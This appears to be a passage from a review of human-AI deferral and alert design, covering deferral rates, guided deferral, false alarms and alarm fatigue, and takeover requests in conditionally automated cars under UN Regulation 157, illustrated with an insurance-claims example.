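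The kitchen claim resembles the hospital cases more than the photographs. The system has confirmed that the policy was in force and that the customer's name matches, and has left open whether the pipe burst. Two ticks and a blank would invite the handler to treat the blank as a failed check. It would be safer to put the open point as a question, "Did the pipe burst or drip? The system has not judged this", and to require an answer with neither option already selected. (An AI agent that stops in the middle of a task has the larger problem of also handing over what it has already done.)

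### How often the system defers

The person who receives cases learns about the system from the pattern of its deferrals as well as the wording of each one. In *Decision Deferral in a Human-AI Joint Face-Matching Task*, Salehi, Chiou and colleagues (2021) varied how often an automated system passed face-matching decisions to a person. They designed the task to resemble security screening, where legal and ethical considerations rule out full automation. When the system deferred more often, sensitivity was higher, which in such tasks usually means a better ability to tell matching faces from different ones. However, the workload was also heavier, fewer cases were processed, and trust in the AI was lower.

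So people trusted the AI less in the conditions where detection was better. This could be reasonable, since a system that defers often can do less by itself. But the distrust should not extend to the cases it decides itself, because the more of its least certain cases it defers, the more accurate it should be on the rest. An insurer could help handlers judge this by showing them the results of spot checks on claims the system settled itself.

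Deferral also affects how people treat the system's advice on later cases. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 455 online participants who made eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an answer, saw a message from an AI adviser, and could then change their answer. One group received advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was judged beneficial, and these participants saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

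The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skill. Among the 115 who rated themselves highest, those who had experienced the silences accepted 53.3% of the later advice, compared with 38.2% for those who had always received advice. Among the other 340, those who had experienced the silences accepted less of the later advice (68.1% compared with 73.4%), but that difference was not statistically significant by itself.

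Among the self-rated experts, the AI's occasional silence seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance of its advice more than it produced a gain. On questions they had first answered wrongly, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% during the experiment in the group that always received advice, and rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%, in the group that sometimes did not. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement, and the self-rated experts did report less mental burden when the AI was sometimes silent. In the researchers' analysis, however, reduced burden accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance, which leaves most of it unexplained.

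This experiment came closer than the others to giving a reason, because participants were told the general policy behind the silences. That policy was untrue, as the researchers chose the silent decisions at random. They also held the quality of advice constant, so that better advice could not explain the result. They tested only this favourable explanation, and point out that admitting uncertainty or giving no explanation might have a different effect. An insurer also could not assume that the same practice suits every handler. Occasional silence might keep a confident handler attentive to the system's advice but deprive a new one of useful help.

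### Adding guidance to a deferred case

In *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) object to how deferral divides the work, because the expert may rely too heavily on the machine when it decides and gets no help when it defers. They propose that the machine supply written guidance but never a ready-made decision, leaving the expert fully responsible. Their results are preliminary and come from a medical diagnosis task.

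A less drastic option is to keep deferral but send the receiver guidance with the case. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, call this *guided deferral*. Their system uses a language model to read written reports of spinal MRI scans and judge whether the patient has a narrowing at particular points in the lower spine. It handles the clear cases itself and defers the uncertain ones, giving the receiver the best reason to think the narrowing is present, the best reason to think it isn't, a short conclusion and a probability.

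In one example, the reason for suspecting a condition was that the report described a narrowed opening pressing on a nerve root. The reason against was that the report never named the condition at that level of the spine. The conclusion was that the condition was possible, with a probability of 60%. This is much more useful than a bare score because a reader can check both reasons against the report in a few seconds. For the kitchen claim, the reasons might read "For a burst: the meter shows a jump in water use that night. Against: the staining has rings, which suggest repeated wetting."

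Strong and colleagues tested the guidance in a live pilot study with 20 researchers who had biomedical backgrounds but did not specialise in spinal disorders. They judged the 30 cases on which the model was least certain, about 5% of the test set. Participants answered each case on their own first, and saw the guidance only if their answer differed from the model's. They could then change their answer. All 20 became more accurate with the guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. Whether they changed their answers depended on whether the model was right, so they were not simply giving way to it.

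The pilot does not show how much of the improvement came from the reasons. Participants saw guidance only when they disagreed with the model, and there were only two possible answers, so the appearance of guidance revealed the model's answer. That alone could have led them to recheck and correct their own. The pilot had no comparison group that learned of the disagreement but saw no reasons, which would have separated the two effects. The procedure also cannot correct an error that the person and the model share, and the wildlife experiment suggests that such errors are common in difficult cases.

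The result does not necessarily contradict the harm that predictions did in that experiment. Bondi and colleagues showed the model's answer with the photograph, before people had decided. Strong and colleagues showed it after people had decided, and included arguments on both sides. The timing, the arguments or the task could explain the difference. Either way, it seems sensible to have receivers commit to an answer before they see the model's. Two-sided guidance also gives them reasons to question the model's answer, which matters because explanations can make people more likely to agree with wrong advice.

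The guidance may also fail to explain why the system deferred. In the pilot, a separate classifier decided whether to defer, based on the language model's internal activity. The guidance, including its probability, came from the text the model generated, so it could describe what made a report hard to interpret without identifying what caused the deferral. This may not matter to a clinician making a diagnosis, provided the arguments are sound. But a supervisor who used the guidance to find out why so many cases reach clinicians would be looking at the wrong evidence.

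Guidance does not always help, so a system could also learn when to attach it. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) describes a system with three options: answer alone, pass the case to a radiologist, or pass it to a radiologist along with the AI's assessment. The test used recorded readings of 324 chest X-rays, which radiologists had made both with and without AI assistance. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists with AI 92.3%. Choosing among the three options raised accuracy to 97.5% while passing about 38% of decisions to a radiologist. A system without the guidance option reached 92.0%.

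Those figures come from a simulation in which nobody received a deferred case. The radiologists who provided the unassisted readings did not think that an AI system had already deferred the X-ray. Sun and colleagues also had to pool the readings of different radiologists into a single imaginary expert, because the combination of radiologists varied from image to image. This pooled expert is likely to be more consistent than whichever doctor is on duty. The system also performed well on two larger collections of X-rays, but for those the researchers simulated the guided readings as well as the AI's answers.

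A version of the system that was given only the condition in question, and no information about the X-ray, also reached 97.5%. It was in effect following a fixed list of who reads each condition best. A truthful explanation for one of its deferrals would therefore be something like "Radiologists with AI assistance have been the most accurate on suspected fractures." An explanation that mentioned a faint line on this patient's rib would be false, even if it looked helpful.

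### Learning when to show the system's answer

Designers can have the system show its answer in some cases and not in others. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system that gives advice only when it is likely to help the person deciding. In a large experiment, participants made better decisions with this system than with advice shown in a fixed way, and they responded to the advice more positively.

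Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, work out the best rule for making this choice. The person always decides, and the system controls only whether its answer appears. For a case x, let r₀(x) be the probability that a person gets it wrong without seeing the answer, and r₁(x) the probability after seeing it. The value of showing the answer is

V(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x).

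Suppose handlers misjudge 30% of claims involving underfloor heating when working alone, and 20% when they see the system's answer. The value of showing the answer is 0.10. If they misjudge 10% of roof claims alone and 15% with the answer, the value is −0.05 and the system should hide its answer. If there is a limit on how often the system can show its answer, the best rule is to show it in the cases with the highest values, but never where the value is negative, even if the limit hasn't been reached.

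The two error rates are hard to estimate because no one can judge the same claim for the first time both with and without help. The method therefore needs past decisions from some people who saw the system's answer and others who did not. An insurer that has always shown handlers the answer has no data for r₀, the error rate without help, and would have to hide the answer on a random sample of claims for a while.

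Giacchetta and colleagues first tested the rule on recorded decisions from two tasks. Always showing people the system's output lowered their accuracy in one task and raised it substantially in the other. When spotting fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time alone and 76% when they always saw a model's prediction. Under the learned rule, which could show the prediction on up to 30% of emails, accuracy reached about 81%. When identifying noisy images, people saw a shortlist of likely labels instead of a single prediction. Always showing the shortlist raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%, and the learned rule added at most another point.

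They also tried a simpler rule that showed the prediction on the most uncertain emails. It never did better than showing nothing, because uncertainty indicates how hard a case is, not whether the prediction will help. Deferral systems often select cases by their uncertainty, but a score that is good enough to decide which claims go to a handler may not help decide whether the handler should see the system's answer.

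Two live studies with 545 participants had more modest results. Each participant classified 20 emails or images. The learned rule decided when some participants saw help, while others could request it for up to 6 or 14 items. Participants using the learned rule were more accurate on images (80% compared with 77%), but accuracy on emails did not differ significantly (82% and 83%). Neither study included people who always or never saw the help, so the evidence that showing it selectively works better than either policy comes only from recorded decisions.

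The email study suggests that a good rule for showing predictions can disappoint in practice because people don't follow all the predictions it shows. If participants had followed every one, their accuracy would have been 85%. They followed 96% of the predictions they had requested but only 85% of those that appeared unasked. Part of this gap may reflect who requests help, since people who have already made up their minds have little reason to do so. For a deferred claim, an insurer could let the handler press a button to see the system's leaning after recording a first opinion. Handlers who pressed it would probably take the answer seriously, which helps only if the system is right often enough about the claims it defers.

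## Alerts, false alarms and the habit of ignoring them

A deferral only helps if someone notices it and acts on it. People who judge photographs or X-rays in an experiment have the case in front of them and little else to do, but a handler with sixty open files or a nurse with several patients has to stop other work to respond. If a system interrupts people needlessly too often, they may respond slowly or not at all.

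### How many alerts are warranted

Engineers treat an alert as a detector with four possible outcomes. If the condition it is meant to detect is present, sounding is a hit and staying silent is a miss. If the condition is absent, sounding is a false alarm and staying silent is a correct rejection.

A smoke alarm is meant to signal a fire, and a deferral is meant to signal a case that a person would decide better than the system alone. A false alarm is then a deferral where the person adds nothing, as when the handler spends twenty minutes on the kitchen claim and reaches the same correct decision that the system had withheld. A miss is a claim that the system settles wrongly and a handler would have settled correctly.

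An insurer can count these false alarms only if its software records the answers it withheld. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the handler changed the outcome. The definition also doesn't suit some deferrals. For example, if by law only a person may issue refusals, deferring them is necessary even when the handler agrees with the software every time.

Let b be the share of cases that need a person, h the share of those that the system flags, and f the share of all other cases that it flags. Then

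share of alerts that are warranted = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f).

The positive predictive value of an alert is the share of flagged cases that warranted a flag. Suppose that 1% of claims need a person, and that the system flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 claims, 100 need a person, and the system flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Handlers therefore receive 590 claims, of which 95, or about 16%, need a person.

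The detector is right about 95% of the claims that need a person and 95% of those that don't, so the low figure comes from the rarity of claims that need one. If 10% of claims needed a person, 68% of alerts would be warranted. If an insurer improved its software so that only 0.5% of claims needed a person, and the detector stayed the same, the warranted share would fall to about 9% and handlers would spend more of their queue on false alarms.

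The insurer can move the threshold at which the system defers. The table shows the effect per 10,000 claims, on the standard assumption that the detector's scores for the two kinds of claim follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Alerts that are warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 83 | 17 | 99 | 46% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| Loose | 99 | 1 | 1,658 | 6% |

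Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one catches four more claims and adds 1,163 false alarms. At $60 a review and $500 a mistake, the insurer would spend about $70,000 to save $2,000. The extra false alarms might be worth it if each miss were a patient who had stopped breathing, and designers of safety alarms tend to choose loose thresholds. But this calculation assumes that people treat the last alert of the week as carefully as the first.

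### Compliance and reliance

Compliance with a detector means acting when it sounds, and reliance on it means taking no action while it is silent. *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (Meyer, 2001) introduced this distinction. In its experiment, students monitored a simulated production process using a warning light. They only partly adjusted their responses to how valid the warnings were, and kept responding to invalid ones until the end.

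*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) analysed how people ought to respond to warning systems. Compliance with alerts should depend only on how often alerts are right, and reliance on silence only on how often silences are right. At the middle threshold above, 16% of alerts and 99.95% of silences are right. An ideal member of staff would therefore doubt each deferral but have almost no doubt about the claims the system settled.

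People do not keep compliance and reliance completely separate. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to follow a drifting target and pressed a key whenever a hard-to-read gauge left its safe range. This failure occurred in 40 of the 80 trials, each of which lasted half a minute. One group had no alert and another had a perfect one. For a third group, the alert caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. For the fourth, the alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect alerts were right on 60% of trials, and participants knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

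Participants whose alert missed some failures still complied when it sounded, responding to the failure in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as the group with the perfect alert (0.41). The group with false alarms took 1.69 seconds, longer than people with no alert (0.91), apparently because they checked the gauge before believing the alert. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alarms.

False alarms also damaged reliance. The false-alarm group's alert never missed a failure, so participants had no reason to watch the gauge while the alert was silent. They were evidently watching it anyway, because their tracking error before any alert averaged 243, compared with 131 or less in both the group with a perfect alert and the group with none. Tracking error in the group whose alert missed failures was 182, which was not statistically significantly different from the false-alarm group's.

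Distrust may not have been the cause. The faulty alert sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, so participants had good reason to look at the gauge early to prepare. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation, but note that prepared participants should have decided faster, whereas these participants decided more slowly. They also suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and lower people's opinion of the whole system.

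Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) tested that last idea in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. They asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred images, each preceded by a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat"). Since a cue always appeared and participants learned after every image whether they had been right, they could notice a wrong green cue as easily as a wrong red one. For two groups, red cues were right 90% of the time and green cues either 75% or 95% of the time. For the other two groups, green cues were right 90% of the time and red cues either 75% or 95%.

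The accuracy of the green cues didn't affect how people responded to red ones. But when a quarter of the red cues were wrong, participants gave no measurable weight to the green cues, even though 90% of those were right. Visibility alone therefore doesn't explain the asymmetry. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, so any loss of confidence makes them stop relying on the absence of an alarm. This caution hurt performance in all four groups, where participants would have done better by simply following the cues.

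False alarms may not do more harm than misses when the detector is good. The thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* reports a simulated baggage-screening study with an aid that was right 95% of the time. It found no evidence that the aid's false alarms did more harm than its misses.

If the asymmetry holds for deferrals, five needless deferrals for each useful one could make the insurer's staff doubt even the claims the system settles on its own.

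### Crying wolf

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond late, or not at all, to true alerts after many false ones. It appears readily in laboratories, where Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm group responded slowly, but working professionals do not always show it. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often.

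Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, which probably explains much of this result. They were watching the traffic themselves and used the alert as a second check. A claims handler can't spot a claim that needs attention among thousands until the system defers it, so the finding should reassure the insurer less than it might reassure an air traffic manager.

False alarms can also do harm when people keep responding to them. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) studied a set of conflict alerts, 99.9% of which experts judged to be false. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 73% reported a heavier workload and 38% a poorer grasp of the traffic situation. The survey recorded the controllers' own impressions and did not measure whether they missed anything.

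People can do worse with an unreliable alert than with none. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, combined 34 comparisons from 12 studies and found that, on average, people did better with an aid than without one once it was right about 65% of the time. An earlier review by Wickens and Dixon put the threshold at 70%. Designers may be tempted to treat these figures as the minimum acceptable reliability.

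The estimates are too uncertain for that. In Rein and colleagues' analysis, the 95% confidence interval for the crossing point runs from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did any harm, and the crossing point could not be estimated without them. Both came from one research group and used similar tasks.

Percentage correct is also a poor measure when the condition is rare. An alarm that never sounded would be correct on 99% of the insurer's claims. Rein and colleagues had the same problem assessing a tool that predicts aircraft conflicts. The tool passed or failed the 65% test depending on how many uneventful pairs of aircraft they counted as cases where it was correct not to give an alert.

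Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the share of alerts that were warranted and the benefit people got from them. The benefit seems to depend heavily on what else the person has to do. In one driving study they included, warnings that were right 56% of the time helped people who had no other task. Dixon and colleagues' students also had to follow a target, and alerts that were right just as often badly hurt their performance. A deferral rate that works for a dedicated review team may therefore be too high for staff who fit reviews around other work.

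### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Very large numbers of alarms can desensitise intensive care staff, who then respond late, inadequately or not at all. This is called alarm fatigue. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports about 820 device alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, and cites studies in which more than 80% needed no clinical intervention. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* cites a range of 85% to 99% for the share of alarms that are false or clinically insignificant.

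Prescribing alerts are closer to deferrals, because they stop a decision so that a clinician can reconsider it. Most warn that two drugs may interact. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled published studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found an override rate of 90%.

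An override can be a good decision, so these numbers don't necessarily show a habit of ignoring alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. That range is so wide that we can infer almost nothing about safety from the override rate. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of alerts about high blood pressure in kidney patients, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts. The most common reason they chose was that they would measure the blood pressure again, which is a response to the alert.

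*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before, but only 4% for all other patients, calculated from the published counts. If clinicians had dismissed alerts purely out of habit, these rates would not differ so much. They may have reasoned that the patient had already tolerated the drug, though some may also have been dismissing an alert they had already seen for the same patient.

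Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for an agreed way to tell whether clinicians override alerts out of fatigue or sound judgement. Of 22 systematic reviews, only one defined alert fatigue measurably, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ray and colleagues argue that if fatigue were the cause, clinicians should override every type of alert at similarly high rates, whether relevant or not. If they wrongly dismiss one type more than others, they may be underestimating that danger. Cutting the number of alerts would help with fatigue, while stating the severity more clearly might do more when clinicians underestimate a danger.

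One proposed measure of alert fatigue is a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has validated the measure yet, but an insurer could easily adopt the idea by having experts re-decide a sample of deferred claims each month and checking whether handlers were catching fewer of the ones that mattered.

Even when prescribers respond to alerts, patients may not benefit. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only seven randomised trials and one cohort study, with 43,413 patients in total. Alerts had a modest effect on prescribing but no statistically significant effect on the harmful interactions they targeted. The odds ratio was 0.86, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.34, so the true effect could be a worthwhile reduction, no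 change or an increase. A designer who reports only that staff accepted more alerts has not shown that anyone benefited.

### Sound, timing and urgency

A sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but it also interrupts everyone nearby. Vibration disturbs only the person wearing the device or sitting in the seat. Text is the least intrusive and can include a reason, but somebody who isn't looking at the screen will miss it. A driver who must take the wheel within seconds needs sound or vibration, while a claims handler usually doesn't.

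Interruptions do harm apart from any loss of trust. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, a voice interrupted the false-alarm group on 72 trials and the group with misses on eight. The researchers suspect that the extra noise itself caused some of the harm.

Alarm standards deal with this by restricting what may count as an alarm. IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for medical equipment, ranks alarms by how serious the harm could be and how soon it would occur. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* explains that a 2020 amendment defines an alarm as actionable if staff are expected to intervene, within a time set by its priority, to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. By this definition, fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms are actionable. For industrial plants, IEC 62682 reserves alarms for conditions that need a timely response from the operator.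 It also requires plants to document each alarm's purpose and required response, and to monitor the alarm system's performance.

Few deferred claims would qualify as alarms under either standard, because nothing gets worse if the handler opens the file an hour later. The rest belong in a queue that the handler checks at set times. A claim from a family whose ceiling is still leaking might justify an interruption. Batching makes customers wait longer, though, and a handler facing forty claims at once may skim them.

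Some alerts fail because they reach the wrong person or come at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that told physicians to verify a new patient's medications but could fire before the pharmacists had finished their part of the work. Another alert prompted nurses to request a suicide assessment because the patient's general problem list included a diagnosis such as depression, regardless of the reason for admission. It also offered no way to act on the prompt.

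A button for postponing an alert can help distinguish bad timing from disagreement. In the kidney study, clinicians chose "remind me next visit" for 14.6% of alerts. If they could only have accepted or overridden the alerts, the system would presumably have recorded many of these as overrides. Postponing can also become a habit. Clinicians pressed the button more than once for a tenth of the postponed alerts.

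Hospitals can also reduce the number of alarms that sound. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which alarm fatigue fell after nurses learned to set alarm limits for individual patients, a change that also reduced false alarms. The paper adds that nurses often keep the default settings. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review by Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, likewise links programmes that combine several measures to fewer non-actionable alarms.

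### Alerts that show likelihood

An alert can show how likely it is that a condition is present, not just whether the system has detected it. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alerts of this kind, called likelihood alarm displays. Participants tracked a target while monitoring a display of four numbers, much as in Dixon and colleagues' later experiment. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that graded alerts could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their attentional load.

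The insurer's figures show the appeal. Suppose the system uses the middle threshold but marks the claims that would also pass the strict one.

| Grade of alert | Alerts | Warranted | Share warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely to need you" | 182 | 83 | 46% |
| "May need you" | 408 | 12 | 3% |

The handler now knows where to spend time, although the system has detected nothing new. The second row carries a risk, because people who learn that only one alert in 34 matters may stop opening them. The insurer would then in effect be using the strict threshold while still producing the extra alerts.

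*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a similar case at a hospital whose prescription-checking system used three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged and warnings stopped 54.2%, but reminders stopped only 1%. Staff received 52,146 reminders, and more than 51,000 of them did not stop a prescription. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the label.

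Colcombe's dissertation also tested graded alerts, on a cockpit display of nearby traffic. Alarms with more false alerts worsened performance on other tasks (tracking and remembering information), and three-stage alerts did not offset the harm from a lower threshold any better than two-stage ones. This doesn't contradict Sorkin and colleagues, who claimed that graded alerts can help, not that they make up for a threshold set too low. It would be sensible for the insurer to put the 408 doubtful cases on a list and have someone check a random sample. If the sample turned up almost no problems, the system could settle the rest.

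### What a short reason can repair

Including a reason in the alert can reduce the time handlers spend on a false alarm. If "no plumber's report" lets a handler see in two minutes instead of ten that a claim is straightforward, the 495 false alarms at the middle threshold take 66 fewer hours to review. Unlike "review required", a specific reason can also show which alerts deserve the most care.

Giving reasons could also help with the misjudged danger that Ray and colleagues describe. A prescriber who dismisses the alert "interaction detected" might heed "this combination can stop the heart". But if every alert is frightening, readers will learn to discount them too.

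Changing the wording of alerts does not change the share that are warranted, and an alert can give a true reason and still not be worth sending. For example, a patient's record may list a penicillin allergy but also show that the patient has since taken penicillin without harm. "Recorded allergy to penicillin" is then an accurate reason for an alert that should not have appeared. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* looks for such alerts in patients' records and warns that clinicians who see too many of them may override alerts out of habit and miss a true one. People who close alerts out of habit will not read the reasons given, and the same risk arises when an AI agent asks its user for permission too often.

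Explaining a detector's weaknesses in advance may not restore sensible reliance either. Dixon and colleagues told the false-alarm group what kind of error to expect, which implied that silence was safe, but these participants still watched the gauge. However, nobody in that experiment was given a reason for a particular alert. Colcombe's graded alerts likewise showed how likely a conflict was, but not why the system suspected one. An insurer could test whether reasons help by adding them to a random half of its deferrals, then comparing how quickly handlers dismissed the unwarranted ones and how many of the warranted ones they caught.

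The reasons staff give for dismissing alerts could help designers decide which alerts to remove, but only if the options staff choose from are informative. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common override reasons such as "Will monitor" revealed little about fatigue. If handlers could choose "the report was already in the file" or "the system's answer was right", the insurer could see what to fix.

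## Requests to take over driving

*Conditionally automated* cars drive themselves on suitable roads and let the driver do something else, provided that the driver can respond to a takeover request within seconds. Researchers have tested explanations for deferral more directly in driving than in other settings, because a simulator lets them repeat the same hazard with different messages.

### From the signal to control

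Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway towards roadworks that close its lane. The handover takes six steps:

1. The car detects, from its map or sensors, that it is approaching something it can't handle.
2. It signals the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration.
3. The driver stops playing a game and looks at the road.
4. The driver puts both hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedals.
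5. The driver works out what is happening, which includes checking the mirrors for a gap in the next lane.
6. The driver brakes or steers.

Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, cite research that allows 3–4 seconds for looking at the road, 7–8 for getting hands and feet into place, and 12–15 for a first glance at the mirrors and instruments. Giving a reason for the takeover is meant to shorten the fifth step, but it can lengthen the earlier ones if the driver stops to listen. The steps can also happen out of order. A startled driver may grab the wheel and swerve before looking in any mirror, so the automation switching off does not reliably show that the driver is ready.

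Many experiments give drivers much less than 12 seconds to take over. Wiehr and colleagues cite Eriksson and Stanton's review of 25 studies of urgent takeovers, in which drivers had 6.37 seconds on average and reacted in 2.96, though both figures varied widely. The averages leave about 3.4 seconds between the reaction and the hazard, enough time for eight or nine spoken words at an ordinary 150 words a minute.

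Drivers who react faster do not necessarily drive better. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds to take over reacted and decided faster than those given seven, but handled the car worse. A meta-analysis of 129 studies found that people took over sooner when the situation was more urgent, and later when they had been using a tablet or similar device. Other researchers found that drivers needed around 40 seconds to regain stable control. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) therefore focuses on the first seconds after the handover, when the risk is higher, and records how people use the pedals and wheel in a full-size simulator.

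Seven seconds remains a common warning time. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) and *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) both describe simulator experiments at Delft University of Technology in which the request came seven seconds before the car would have reached a collision ahead. Each driver took over nine times, each time within a minute of the automation starting. Drivers who expect a request that soon are probably readier than someone who has been watching films for an hour, so these experiments may underestimate how much time drivers need on a real journey.

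### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The main international rule for these cars is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows 130. It calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and sets this timetable:

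| Time since the request began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Show a visual signal, add a sound or a signal the driver can feel, and shut off films and games on its own displays |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the warning and, if moving, include a signal the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Start a *minimum risk manoeuvre* if the driver has not responded |

In a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop in the safest place it can reach, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It keeps driving itself until it stops. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

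When the car knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver does nothing. A car that holds its speed at 130 km/h for the first 10 seconds after the request covers 361 metres, then needs another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop. The request therefore has to come at least 19 seconds and 524 metres ahead.

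Unplanned events give no such margin. The car must issue the request when it detects the problem, and at 130 km/h its forward sensors must have a range of at least 150 metres, which the car covers in just over four seconds. Under the regulation, the car remains responsible for avoiding foreseeable collisions until the driver takes over, with emergency braking if needed. In the Delft experiments, by contrast, the automation could not handle the obstacle. Laboratory takeovers may therefore be harsher than those an approved car should produce.

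The regulation requires little explanation. The display must show a picture of hands and a steering wheel, but explanatory text is optional. The car must visually alert the driver to any failure that affects the system's ability to meet the rules. Otherwise, it can tell the driver to take over without giving a reason.

The car must log whether it asked the driver to take over because of a planned event, an unplanned event, a system failure, an unavailable driver, an empty seat or unfastened belt, or the driver's own use of the brake, accelerator or indicator. Manufacturers therefore already have a truthful reason to give at the moment of the request, although "unplanned event" covers roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. For an unfastened belt, they may use the seat-belt reminder as the takeover sound. A driver who recognises it learns the reason without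 extra delay and doesn't have to search the road for a hazard.

These timings are still current. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, an online list of amendments, includes four later supplements, and none changes them. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that regulators supported another supplement, on safety management, in September 2026. A UN forum has approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). These rules are not yet in force, because countries can still object to the text that the United Nations (2026) circulated in July.

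### Advance notice and explanation compared

Wiehr and colleagues asked whether drivers would prefer more warning, a reason, or both. They recruited 23 people aged 21 to 29, who played a number game on a tablet while a simulated car drove through a city towards a construction zone. Each participant made four drives, each with a different message. In every drive, a beep 15 seconds before the construction zone signalled the request to take over, and another vehicle made the situation more dangerous, for instance by swerving between lanes.

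| Message | 30 seconds before | 15 seconds before | Average rank (1 = best) | Felt time pressure (20-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | Nothing | Beep | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Explanation | Nothing | Beep, then the reason | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Advance notice | Warning that a request is coming | Beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Both | Warning and the reason | Beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

Thirteen participants ranked the combination first, and nobody chose the beep alone. Most of the preference was for the earlier warning rather than the reason. Among messages with advance notice, adding a reason improved the average rank by only 0.17, which was far from statistically significant. Among messages without advance notice, a reason improved the rank by 0.78, but this was also not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

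The ratings of time pressure even suggest that adding a reason made drivers feel more rushed. The average rating was lowest for advance notice alone and more than twice as high when the notice came with a reason. Wiehr and colleagues report that the four messages differed overall on this measure, but they don't test these two separately. Neither trust nor the other measures of workload differed significantly between the messages.

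The length of the explanation probably matters. One explanation described a red car that had changed lanes three times in ten seconds, suggested that its driver might be ill or drunk, and told the participant to take over before the construction zone. Participants heard it in German, but the English version has 35 words and would take about 14 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. When the explanation followed the beep, it would have filled nearly the whole 15-second window. One participant knew from the beep to take over, "but then I forgot because the explanation distracted me." Eight said that the combined message was too long or gave too much information.

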